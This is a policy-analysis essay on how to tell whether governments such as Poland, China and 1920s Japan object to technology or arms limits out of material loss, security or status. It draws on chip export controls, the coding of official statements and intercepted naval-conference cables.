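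Poland produces a little under 1 per cent of the world's output. If it attracted the same share of that spending, it would receive around $9 billion a year. If half of that went on chips at $30,000 each, it would import 150,000 of them annually, three times what the cap allowed over three years. This estimate is high, because America's biggest technology companies account for about $670 billion of the spending and build much of their capacity at home. Chips that approved American companies placed in Poland also would not have counted against the cap. Still, the estimate shows that a forecast based on 5,000 existing chips could be far too low.

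The expected loss can therefore be well above zero even when the central forecast shows no loss. Suppose Poland had a one in ten chance of falling short by 100,000 chips, each worth $10,000 to it. The expected loss would be $100 million. That is small for Poland's economy, but a sensible minister might well object, especially since objecting has little downside.

The rule also required American officials to review the allocations annually after 2027, so countries in the middle tier would depend on decisions that Washington had not yet made. Standerski complained that this made it hard to plan public procurement over several years. His complaint is about material interests, and giving Poland a more respectful label would not have resolved it.

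Another part of the argument is that the label itself could deter investment. An investor choosing between Germany and Poland might pick Germany because a data centre there could keep growing, even if Poland would not reach its cap for years. Rahul Sahgal, who runs the Swiss-American Chamber of Commerce, warned that American investment in Switzerland might fall. This was a prediction, and he represents companies with an interest in the outcome. A researcher could check it by comparing data-centre announcements in the two tiers between January and May 2025, but that period is probably too short to provide enough announcements for a firm conclusion.

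This argument is harder to dismiss than the one about future demand, because it makes low rank a cause of lost income. If Washington had also capped Germany and France at 50,000 chips, Polish companies would have had no more chips than before, but Poland's rank in the EU would have recovered and investors would have had less reason to prefer Germany. If Polish ministers had then stopped protesting, their protests could not have been about a shortage of chips, but they could have been about either status or investment.

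### A ban that did not rank allies

In June 2026 the United States imposed a roughly similar control on AI models instead of chips. Anthropic, an American AI company, had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models. On 12 June it said the US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, rather than try to sort its users by nationality.

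The US blocked foreign access because officials had apparently found ways around the models' safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic called the problem narrow and, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, argued that it did not justify recalling such a widely used model.

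The order treated every other country the same. Poland no longer ranked below Germany, but Britain now ranked level with China. A government that mostly resented being ranked below its neighbours had less to complain about than in 2025, while one that valued its place among America's closest allies had more. Britain also had its own reason to feel slighted, since its AI safety institute had helped to test Fable 5 before the release.

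If allied governments protested publicly, their protests attracted little attention, and no known protest was comparable to the Polish complaints of January 2025. That fits the idea that governments mind being ranked more than being denied access. But it fits a material explanation about as well, because the order was brief and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Governments may also have seen the order as an emergency repair rather than a judgment of their countries' standing. A longer ban that badly hurt allied companies would have been a much better test.

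### What China has lost

China's losses are far larger than Poland's and harder to count. One approach is to measure demand by orders. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wrote that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200 chips by January 2026. That is about as much computing power as a laboratory the size of OpenAI has. An H200 has roughly the same processing score as an H100, so the orders came to about 40 times the Diffusion Rule's national cap.

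Supply was much smaller. IFP reported that Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March, then reportedly stopped production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. The missing 1.75 million chips should not be counted as a loss from American controls, because Washington was by then allowing some sales and part of the delay came from the Chinese government. Buyers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need. The figure still suggests that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they were getting.

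Rented computing power gives another estimate of China's potential loss. A study the same institute released in October 2026 found that overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. If the November rule on remote access cut off all of it, China would lose about a third of a very large total. The direct loss could be smaller but not larger, since Washington may license some of the rentals and Chinese companies can replace others with domestic chips.

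Companies' statements to investors are a useful check on such estimates, because executives may bring down the share price if they exaggerate the damage and face lawsuits if they hide it. The check is imperfect, since executives sometimes blame governments for their own mistakes. On 18 November 2026 Tencent's Martin Lau told investors that Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had begun leasing capacity abroad. He expected this would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models. Alibaba was more cautious a day later, saying that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

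Alibaba's immediate loss of revenue looks modest. *Alibaba's AI ambitions face steep challenge in US chip controls*, in The Straits Times, quotes JPMorgan analysts who put the company's overseas AI revenue at less than 10 per cent of its cloud revenue. Its cloud business brought in nearly 61 billion yuan in the July-to-September quarter, so the revenue at risk was below 6.1 billion yuan, or about 2 per cent of the group's revenue. Alibaba would lose more in later years from weaker models and slower growth, and those losses would not appear in a quarterly report now. JPMorgan expected the rule to hurt firms such as MiniMax more, and analysts at Nomura thought independent laboratories would struggle more than Alibaba or ByteDance to find Nvidia chips for their next models.

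Share prices are a poor measure of the damage. Alibaba's shares had fallen for nine trading days by the time it reported, and its market value was less than half what it had been just over a year earlier. But the nine-day fall began before the rule appeared, and investors were also worried about weak consumer spending in China. A company's decisions are better evidence when they cost it money. In November 2023 Alibaba cancelled a plan to spin off its cloud business, worth $11 billion, and blamed American chip controls. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Shock Move Casts Fresh Pall Over China Inc* reported that Alibaba's shares fell 10 per cent in a day, so acting on its stated concern lowered the company's market value.

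None of these figures includes the security loss, which may be the larger part. Given Washington's stated military aims, Beijing can reasonably count every chip it doesn't get as a possible loss of military strength.

### Why a large loss hides status

Suppose China's material loss is estimated at $40 billion a year, an invented figure, and that the estimate could be wrong by a quarter in either direction, so the true loss might be anywhere from $30 billion to $50 billion. If China also gave one step in rank a weight of $7 billion, as Belmar did, the total would be $47 billion, which is still within that range, so material loss alone could explain it. But if a small ally's loss is somewhere between zero and $200 million, even a status weight of $1 billion would be five times the largest plausible loss, and the ally would behave in ways that its lost chips could not explain.

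Adding a status grievance to China's material losses might raise the chance of a formal protest only from 98 per cent to 99, so the protest is almost no evidence of the grievance. Poland's present loss was so small that it might well have stayed silent, so its protest is stronger evidence of a status grievance.

More precise estimates of China's loss would help a little, but we can learn more from times when its supply of chips changes and its treatment as an adversary stays nearly the same, or the reverse.

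## Coding the words of an objection

A government's statements are the easiest evidence to get of why it objects, but readers tend to notice the words that fit the motive they expected, such as "hegemony" for wounded pride or "supply chains" for a trade dispute. Coding reduces this problem. Researchers break a text into small pieces and label each one from a fixed list, following written rules that other people can apply to the same text.

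### The procedure

The analyst chooses the texts by a rule before reading them, for instance every reply by China's commerce ministry to a new American chip control. Without a rule, it is too easy to pick the angriest texts. The analyst then splits each text into claims, one for each separate accusation, harm, demand or threat. "This hurts our companies and breaks the rules" contains two claims. Each claim gets one code. The examples come from the case of the delivery driver who had to sign the caretaker's book.

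| Code | What the claim is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or respect | Inferior treatment, exclusion from a group, or who comes first | "Nobody else has to sign a book" |
| Economic loss | Lost trade, income, industry or growth | "I miss two deliveries every morning" |
| Security | Lost strength, dependence on a rival, or danger | "The caretaker's brother is suing me" |
| Legal rule | A broken law, agreement or procedure | "The committee never voted on this" |
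| Threat | What the speaker will do in response | "I'll stop paying the service charge" |
| No grievance | Bare disapproval, insults, reports of events, calls to cooperate | "I am very unhappy about this" |

A code records what a claim is about but not why somebody made it. The code "legal rule" doesn't match any one of the three motives, because a government can cite a broken rule whether its grievance is about money, security or status.

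Two people code the same claims separately, and the analyst measures how far they agree. Finally, the analyst checks which claims the speaker makes in every dispute.

### The statement of 17 November

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) answered the American rule on remote access the day after it appeared. MOFCOM's *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问* (2026) is the Chinese original of the reply, and Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) has an English version. The reply contains 12 claims, not counting an opening remark that China had noted the situation.

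| Claim | Code |
|---|---|
| The United States stretches the concept of national security | Legal rule |
| It abuses export controls | Legal rule |
| It interferes in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies | Economic loss |
| It departs from what the two countries' leaders agreed | Legal rule |
| It undermines market rules and the international trading order | Legal rule |
| It disrupts the world's chip supply chains | Economic loss |
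| China is strongly dissatisfied and firmly opposed | No grievance |
| Washington should return to consultation and cooperation | No grievance |
| China will take countermeasures if Washington persists | Threat |
| China will protect its sovereignty | Legal rule |
| China will protect its security | Security |
| China will protect its development interests | Economic loss |

Five claims concern rules, three concern economic losses, and none clearly concerns rank. The opening complaint shows why coders need written instructions. It contains the words "national security", so a careless coder might mark it as a security claim, but the ministry was accusing Washington of misusing a legal excuse.

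Two codes, those for the leaders' agreement and for sovereignty, are debatable. If a second coder marked both claims as rank or respect but agreed with the rest of the table, the two coders would agree on 10 of the 12 claims, or 83 per cent.

That figure is flattering, because coders who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa, a measure that the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

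kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find chance agreement, the analyst multiplies the two coders' shares for each code and adds up the results.

| Code | First coder | Second coder | Chance of both choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank or respect | 0 | 2 | 0 × 2 ÷ 144 = 0 |
| Economic loss | 3 | 3 | 9 ÷ 144 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 144 |
| Legal rule | 5 | 3 | 15 ÷ 144 |
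| Threat | 1 | 1 | 1 ÷ 144 |
| No grievance | 2 | 2 | 4 ÷ 144 |

Chance agreement totals 30 ÷ 144, or 0.208, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.208) ÷ (1 − 0.208) = 0.79. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Many researchers accept anything above 0.7 or 0.8, so 0.79 would usually pass.

It shouldn't pass here, because the coders disagreed about every claim that either of them marked as rank. If the analyst merges the other codes into "not rank", the first coder uses that label for all 12 claims and the second for 10. Observed agreement is still 10 out of 12, but chance agreement is also 10 out of 12, so kappa falls to 0. A study of status grievance therefore has to report kappa for the rank code separately. It also needs a few hundred claims, since one changed mark in a sample of 12 changes the result a great deal. When kappa is low, the coders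 should rewrite the rule that caused the disagreement and test it on new texts.

### The ministry's usual wording

Much of the November statement is standard language. When asked in November 2024 about expected US chip controls, MOFCOM (2024) opposed overstretching national security and abusing export controls. The ministry repeated both phrases in September 2025 and again that October, when the United States added Chinese companies to a list that restricts their purchases. Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesperson complained in June 2026 about supply chains and the international trading order. If the ministry would use a phrase whatever its motive, the phrase doesn't help identify that motive.

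Some of the standard words sound like status grievance. The 2024 reply included "discriminatory". When American regulators restricted foreign telecom companies and testing laboratories in April 2026, MOFCOM (2026) accused them of "discriminating" in a sentence that also contained the usual complaint about national security. In its September 2025 reply to the new company listings, the ministry accused Washington of "bullying". A coder should still mark such claims as rank or respect, but the analyst then has to check whether the ministry uses these words more in disputes that lower China's rank than in those that only cost it money.

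Departures from the formula deserve more attention. In August 2025 Washington removed the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix from a list of companies with standing permission to receive controlled goods. MOFCOM began its reply with a short account of how the chip industry developed across borders. It then called the American move selfish, which is harsher than its usual wording but is a moral accusation rather than a complaint about rank. When American officials proposed sanctions over distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs, MOFCOM objected to "stigmatizing Chinese companies". That comes closer to a complaint about respect, because a stigma harms a company's reputation even if the company loses no sales.

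The least routine parts of the November statement are specific to this rule. The ministry mentioned trade between Chinese and foreign companies because the rule reached data centres in other countries, and it cited the leaders' agreement because that diplomacy was recent. Apart from the standard phrases, the statement is mostly a complaint about lost trade and a broken bargain.

Comparisons of this kind should use the original language. Global Times' English version has the United States "generalizing" the concept of national security, while the ministry's own translators usually write "overstretching", so a computer search for repeated English phrases would miss the match. The foreign ministry also criticised the rule on 17 November, and Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chip* translated part of its complaint as "long-arm jurisdiction", a charge that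 America applies its laws abroad. Infobae's *China califica de "coerción económica" las nuevas restricciones de EEUU* (2026) translated the same charge as "extralimitación de funciones", roughly "exceeding one's powers", which omits the reference to acting abroad.

An old phrase can sound like a new level of anger if it is vivid. The foreign ministry warned of a "technological iron curtain" in December 2026, after the November rule, but a Global Times commentary from March 2025, *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy*, had already used the image.

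### The replies to the call to slow AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow development of their most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed it. Two days later a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, about the proposal. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. He added that AI affected the well-being of all humanity and called for open and inclusive development.

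In English, Guo seems to be dismissing fears about dangerous AI. The Chinese wording in *狠踩大陸AI發展？*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". The Reuters question he was answering also mentioned the idea that a Chinese advantage in AI could be a security risk. He may have been objecting to descriptions of China as a threat, which would be a complaint about respect. On that reading, his answer has one claim about respect, one about a disrupted governance process (coded as legal rule), and four with no grievance. On the English reading, it has no claim about respect.

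The Global Times, a state-backed tabloid, was far more explicit. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) called the tabloid's article an editorial and translated its description of Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook". Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) reprinted the full Chinese text, which contains 15 claims, not counting sentences that only report events.

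| Code | Claims in the Global Times editorial |
|---|---|
| Rank or respect (4) | The plan protects American hegemony in advanced technology; it shuts China out of global AI governance; it resembles another American initiative that excludes China; China is too large and open a supplier to leave out |
| Economic loss (3) | The plan would choke off China's access to chips, chipmaking equipment and American models; it uses technical barriers and control of the rules to hold back Chinese AI; excluding China would raise the cost of developing AI |
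| Security (1) | Excluding China would make loss of control over AI more likely |
| Legal rule (1) | The plan abandons shared governance and politicises a technical problem |
| Threat (0) | None |
| No grievance (6) | The call has unmasked some Americans in technology; it is a Cold War playbook; the risks of AI are real and shared; the "quiet AI Cold War" is hypocritical and short-sighted; seeking safety while containing China is a delusion; such pacing is pointless |

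Another coder might count three claims about rank by treating the other American initiative as a trade matter, or five by reading "hold back Chinese AI" as a complaint about who comes first. On either count, rank is far more prominent than in the commerce ministry's statement. Most of these claims are about membership in the group that governs AI, and only the one about hegemony is clearly about who comes first.

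China Daily, another state newspaper, made a similar complaint about membership. It compared the three American companies to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*.

The September replies do not establish that China resists AI restraint because of status. As Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, the essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". It called for action against smuggling and remote access to data centres too. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reported that Amodei expected his measures to "widen America's lead significantly" over three to five years. Even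 a Chinese government with no interest in rank would have had good reason to object to that, so the replies are poor evidence of how China would receive a restraint proposal without chip bans.

An earlier attack on Anthropic suggests that the chip bans were important. In May 2026 the company published a policy paper advising Washington to do more to slow Chinese AI. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticised the paper in much the same terms as the September criticism, months before Amodei called for a slowdown. A proposal to hold China back was therefore enough to provoke this kind of article. The call for a slowdown may still have contributed to the September criticism, and nobody knows what the same newspapers would have written about an equal limit on both countries.

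The Chinese press also does not always attack Amodei. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes a sympathetic Chinese account of one of his earlier essays. The account called him "gentle and elegant", even though he already supported chip controls and the essay presented the Chinese Communist Party as an existential threat. If insults were enough to cause an angry response, that essay should have caused one. But a single friendly article is weak evidence, and a warning about the future may matter less to Beijing than a plan backed by three powerful companies.

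### Grievances that speakers choose to voice

The two main texts differ in almost every way that could affect their wording. One is a commerce ministry's reply to a binding American rule, and the other is a tabloid's attack on a businessman's essay. The ministry's job is to talk about trade, while the tabloid needs readers. The choice of article also affects the results. The Global Times ran another report on Amodei in which Chinese experts focused on Anthropic's commercial motives, and coding that report would have produced fewer claims about rank and more about business rivalry.

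Comparing one speaker's replies to different measures removes some of these problems. Guo responded to questions about the September essay by talking about governance and threat narratives, and did not mention trade. When reporters asked about the November rule, he accused Washington of economic coercion and of suppressing China's high-tech industries, and said the rule harmed Chinese companies and supply chains. Since the spokesman was the same, the change in subject probably came from the measures or from the reporters' questions.

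Coding can identify the grievance that a speaker chose to voice and, with enough texts, show when that choice changes. It can't show which grievance motivates the government. A ministry may prefer to talk about rules because other trading nations will take its side, even if its leaders are furious about China's rank. Another government may talk about humiliation because it hopes to get something in exchange for stopping.

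### Angry words and later action

If angry language reliably came before action that required sacrifice, it would at least show how strongly a government felt. The political scientists Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe studied a related question through two survey experiments in China, reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). The experiments concerned territorial and maritime disputes. Weiss and Dafoe varied what respondents read about their government's words and conduct, and asked whether they approved of its performance.

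Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of bluster, Weiss and Dafoe's term for vague threats that the government did not carry out. Approval also rose when the government stressed a shared history of injustice by foreign powers.

The last result matters most for coding, because if talk of past humiliation wins public approval, a government has a reason to use it even in disputes that are really about money or in which it plans to do nothing. Explicit threats are better evidence of intent because a government that breaks them loses support at home. But the experiments measured what citizens thought and did not test whether the government's words predicted its actions. People may also care less about broken promises over chip licences than over territory.

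These findings suggest coding how specific a threat is, separately from how angry it sounds. On 17 November the commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if Washington persisted, while the foreign ministry promised only "necessary measures". The commerce ministry committed itself a little further, but it named no target or date, so it could later respond in almost any way, or not at all, without clearly breaking its word.

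Standard phrases can still be informative if officials choose among them carefully. In *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), Paul Godwin and Alice Miller examined the warnings Beijing issued before using military force, including in Korea, India and Vietnam. They described a fairly consistent set of phrases that grew more severe as a crisis developed. If so, a move from one standard phrase to a stronger one is worth watching for. But we can't tell from cases that ended in fighting how often the same warnings were not followed by force. Officials may also choose their phrases less carefully in trade disputes than before a war.

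Strong language can also come after the action. In June 2026 China placed 10 American entities on an export-restriction list and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. At a press conference on 25 June, MOFCOM (2026) blamed the "egregious" American practice of listing Chinese firms as military companies. The ministry was explaining a decision it had already made, so its wording could not have predicted that decision. A fair test of whether strong language predicts action would use only statements made before a response, and compare how often action followed angry statements and mild ones.

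### Coding with language models

That test would need thousands of statements, more than two people can comfortably code. Language models can code them cheaply, but their mistakes can change the result. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Joachim Baumann and colleagues used 18 models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social-science studies, then tested more than 2,000 hypotheses on the labels. The labels led to wrong conclusions for about a third of the hypotheses with the best models and about half with small ones. The study covered social science in general, not diplomatic protests specifically, and newer models may do better.

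Claims about rank are hard to code accurately because they are uncommon. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 claims concern rank, and a model finds 90 of them but also wrongly marks 5 per cent of the other 900. It will mark 135 claims as rank, and 45 of those, a third, will be wrong, even though its overall accuracy is 94.5 per cent.

The errors do more damage if they differ by country. A model trained on many texts about Chinese "national humiliation" might label a sentence as wounded pride when it comes from China and as a trade complaint when it comes from Switzerland. An analyst can check for this by swapping the country names and running the model again. People should also code a random sample of the original texts without seeing the model's labels, and the analyst should report the rank code's error rate for each country.

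## Comparing public statements with private positions

Coding shows which grievance a government voices. To find out whether the government means it, an analyst can read what its officials write when they expect no outsider to see it. Suppose the delivery driver tells a residents' meeting that signing the caretaker's book is an insult, then writes to his business partner about the dispute. If the letter discusses only missed deliveries, the talk of insult was probably just for the meeting. If he is still angry about the book, he probably does mind signing it. And if he tells his partner he would settle for an open gate between seven and nine, he has revealed what he would accept in return for dropping the complaint.

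Governments send letters like this to their negotiators. Rivals rarely get to read them during a dispute, but in 1921 American officials did.

### The Japanese cables of 1921

On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a naval conference in Washington with a plan to stop building battleships and other capital ships for ten years. The United States, Britain and Japan would also scrap 78 ships between them, which would leave their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Baron Kato Tomosaburo, wanted Japan's share to be 7 instead of 6.

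Herbert Yardley ran a secret codebreaking bureau in New York for the War and State Departments, and his staff read the cables between Kato and Tokyo. *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) compares those cables with what Kato told reporters and the other delegations.

| Date in 1921 | What Japan said openly | What the secret cables contained |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October | | Tokyo wants a "proper ratio" and a Pacific left much as it is |
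| 16–17 November | Kato tells reporters that 10:7 is absolutely necessary, then hours later asks for slightly more than 60 per cent | The delegation plans to ask for 10:7, and for equality in aircraft carriers |
| 19 November | | Tokyo sends three versions of its plan, from 10:7.5 to 10:7 |
| 28 November | | Tokyo sets out four steps: 10:7; then 10:6.5; then 10:6 if Japan keeps its new battleship *Mutsu* and the powers limit Pacific fortifications; and last, if unavoidable, Hughes's plan as it stands |
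| 2 December | Kato tells Hughes and the British delegate, Lord Balfour, that Japan needs 10:7 and that his government supports him | |
| 10 December | | Tokyo gives up 10:7 and wants an agreement on fortifications in return |
| 15 December | The three powers announce that they will leave most of their Pacific island bases as they are | |

Yardley's staff finished translating the cable of 28 November on 2 December, the same day Kato was insisting on a 10:7 ratio. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley* describes the cable as permission to accept Hughes's ratio if pressed, and says that Hughes then only had to keep pressing. Yardley compared reading it to seeing an opponent's hidden card in poker.

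The poker story leaves out the fortifications. If Tokyo had only been bluffing about 10:7, the cables would show the lowest ratio it would accept but little about its motive. The condition attached to the third step is better evidence of motive.

### Why 70 per cent was worth fighting for

Japan's strategists expected a war with the United States to be decided by one great battle in the Pacific. They doubted Hughes's ratio would leave them strong enough to win it, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute.

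The difference between 70 and 60 looks small, but naval planners of the time had a reason to think it was large. A fleet with more ships fires more shells and also gives the enemy more targets to spread its own fire across, so its advantage counts twice. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester turned this into a formula during the First World War. Suppose that the two fleets have strengths A and J, their ships are equally good, and each fleet loses strength at a rate proportional to the size of the other:

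dA/dt = −kJ and dJ/dt = −kA

It follows that A² − J² stays the same throughout the battle. Fighting power therefore depends on the square of a fleet's size, which is why the formula is called the square law. If the American fleet is set at 100, a Japanese fleet of 70 has 49 per cent of the American fleet's fighting power, because 70² ÷ 100² = 0.49. A fleet of 60 has 36 per cent.

| Japanese fleet (American fleet = 100) | Japanese fighting power (American = 100) | American strength left after a fight to the finish | American losses before the battle that would make the sides equal |
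|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 49 | 71 | 30% |
| 65 | 42 | 76 | 35% |
| 60 | 36 | 80 | 40% |

The drop from 70 to 60 cut the size of Japan's fleet by a seventh but its fighting power by more than a quarter. The last column matters most, because the American fleet would have had to cross an ocean first. Submarines, breakdowns and a shortage of fuel might have removed 30 per cent of it on the way, but Japan would have been optimistic to expect 40 per cent.

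A fleet that can repair and refuel at a fortified base in Guam or the Philippines arrives in better condition than one that comes straight from Hawaii. If the lack of such bases cut the American fleet from 100 to 86, a Japanese fleet of 60 would again have 49 per cent of its power ((60 ÷ 86)² = 0.49). A limit on fortifications that had this effect would therefore have made up for the whole difference between the two ratios. Nobody at the conference is known to have worked out that figure, and the formula simplifies real battles, but a 14 per cent loss is easy to imagine.

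### What Japan's fallback implies

Japan would have had the smallest of the three navies at a ratio of 10:7, 10:6.5 or 10:6. If Tokyo had objected mainly to ranking below Britain and the United States, none of these ratios would have helped, and neither would a ban on new gun batteries in Guam. Tokyo asked for something that restored military strength and accepted the lower ratio once its request was met, as we would expect if its objection came from a security interest.

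Japanese officials also used military arguments among themselves. On 1 December Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, an arms race would leave Japan with less than the 60 per cent it was refusing. Later that month he described the limits on the Philippines and Guam as "very advantageous to the national defence of Japan". According to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he also recognised that limits on Japan's navy would bring a smaller and less threatening American one. Cost mattered too, since naval construction took up to a third of the national budget.

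The cables showed that Admiral Kato's private reasons matched his public ones, but the ratio he would accept was different. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from Hughes, quotes his public claim to slightly more than 60 per cent, which he based on Japan's "geographical position". He had not complained about status, so the cables did not expose a false complaint about it.

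There are also signs that Japan was addressing a domestic audience. The government in Tokyo admitted in early December that it had worked with the navy ministry and "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support 10:7. It added that it could not control the press much longer, and that nationalists would gain if Japan seemed to be giving in. In a private conversation on 1 December, Balfour asked Kato whether an understanding on Pacific bases would help explain 10:6 to the Japanese public, and Kato agreed that it would. According to State Department records, an American official who later searched the unpublished minutes for the origin of the clause on fortifications found this same conversation. So the clause was partly a face-saving concession. But Kato and Tokyo then argued for weeks about which islands it covered, which suggests that they wanted more than something to show the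 newspapers.

Concern for Japan's standing does appear elsewhere in the cables. In July, before Tokyo had agreed to attend, Japanese diplomats complained that the other powers had made Japan the "goat" for every problem in the region. The ambassador in London urged Tokyo to accept the invitation because a delay would make Japan look suspicious. This private worry about how others saw Japan pushed the country towards attending the conference.

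The Japanese delegation's plan to ask for equality in aircraft carriers may have been another sign of status grievance. But Kato had said publicly that Japan might want to come close to the larger navies in purely defensive ships, so it could also have been a military request. Japan gave it up, and the treaty set Japan's carrier tonnage at 60 per cent of the American figure too.

The evidence supports only the conclusion that security interest decided how Tokyo answered the 10:6 proposal in November and December 1921, and that any status grievance was too weak to prevent a deal once Japan had its compensation. Many Japanese naval officers still hated the ratio, and in 1934 a different government demanded parity.

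### How far to trust the cables

Markle inferred from the cables that the demand for 10:7 began with the delegation in Washington and not with Tokyo. This is doubtful, because The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes 70 per cent as a minimum that Japanese naval planners had set. The delegates could have discussed it with the planners before sailing, in which case they would not have needed to cable about it.

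His warning against giving codebreakers too much credit was better founded. The American ambassador in Tokyo, Charles Warren, was sending Hughes much the same news without breaking any codes. On 17 November the prime minister told Warren that Japan was satisfied with the proportions, with "slight modifications". On the 30th Warren reported that the demand for 10:7 seemed to have little support within the government. Hughes could have learned roughly where Japan would settle from Warren alone, but the decrypted cables show the link between the ratio and the fortifications much more clearly. Having two sources that agreed also made each more believable.

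### What China has asked for

Nobody outside a few governments has read secret Chinese instructions about AI chips. The nearest substitutes are reports of what Chinese officials asked for in negotiations.

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that Beijing wanted the United States to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that supplies data to an AI processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei and other Chinese companies need it to make their own AI chips.

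Finished Nvidia chips would have relieved China's shortage sooner than memory, but they would also have made China more dependent on an American supplier. Memory would help China make chips that Washington could not later withhold. The request for memory therefore fits a security interest best and an economic interest fairly well. It had little to do with how Washington ranked China, since the United States could have granted it and still treated China as an adversary. Status remains a possible motive, because a proud government might also prefer to build its own chips. The report of the request came through people in Washington who may have had their own reasons to publicise it, perhaps to stop the concession.

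Later talks are informative because Chinese leaders seem to have largely stopped raising export controls. In The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that Xi Jinping had regularly raised the controls with President Biden. Under President Trump, the subject nearly disappeared from the leaders' meetings. After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the two sides had not discussed chip controls there, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*. When Xi visited Washington that September, neither government mentioned the controls in its first account of the results.

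Most of the controls were still in force, so China was still being treated as an adversary, but its need for foreign chips had fallen. The Korea Times cited a forecast that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, and Chan attributed the change to China's growing confidence in its own industry. An objection looks material if it fades as the material loss shrinks while the treatment stays the same.

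Two other explanations are possible. Greer said in September that Washington had taken national-security controls "off the table", and negotiators may not bother to ask for what they can't get. If Xi did have a status grievance, the ceremony of the summits, including a state visit and a White House dinner, may also have eased it just as China's need for chips was falling.

The public complaints resumed as soon as Washington released the remote-access rule in November. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks over new chip* (2026) reported that Beijing condemned the rule hours before Trump was due to meet Xi again in Shenzhen. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump says only older chips should be sold to China* (2026), Trump said that he wanted only older chips sold to China and that the two governments were discussing an agreement, but he gave no details. A record of those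 discussions would be useful. If Chinese negotiators asked for a higher limit on rented computing power, they were trying to reduce a material loss. If they asked Washington to stop naming China in the rule but did not ask it to change the limit, they cared more about how the rule treated China, or at least about how it looked.

### The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first intergovernmental talks on AI. Before the meeting, a US official told reporters that policies to protect American technology were not open for negotiation, according to South China Morning Post (2024). The Chinese side still complained about them. PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying it had expressed "a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure". An analysis from RSIS (2024), a school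 of international studies in Singapore, took this to mean the chip controls.

In 2024 China raised a demand it had been told it could not win. That weakens the idea that Chinese officials were quiet in 2026 only because Washington had refused to discuss the subject, though a meeting of diplomats is different from a meeting of presidents. It may also suggest that the grievance was real, since complaining took up time in a short meeting and gained nothing. But the ministry published its complaint within a day, and it may have raised the subject mainly so that it could publicly say it had.

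A delegation is a little harder to choose for show than the wording of a public statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists six Chinese bodies, including the state planning commission and the ministries of science and industry. The commerce ministry, which usually responds to American export controls, is not among them. China seems to have sent the officials it needed to discuss AI policy, but not those it would have needed to bargain over chips. The list may be incomplete, so this is only weak evidence.

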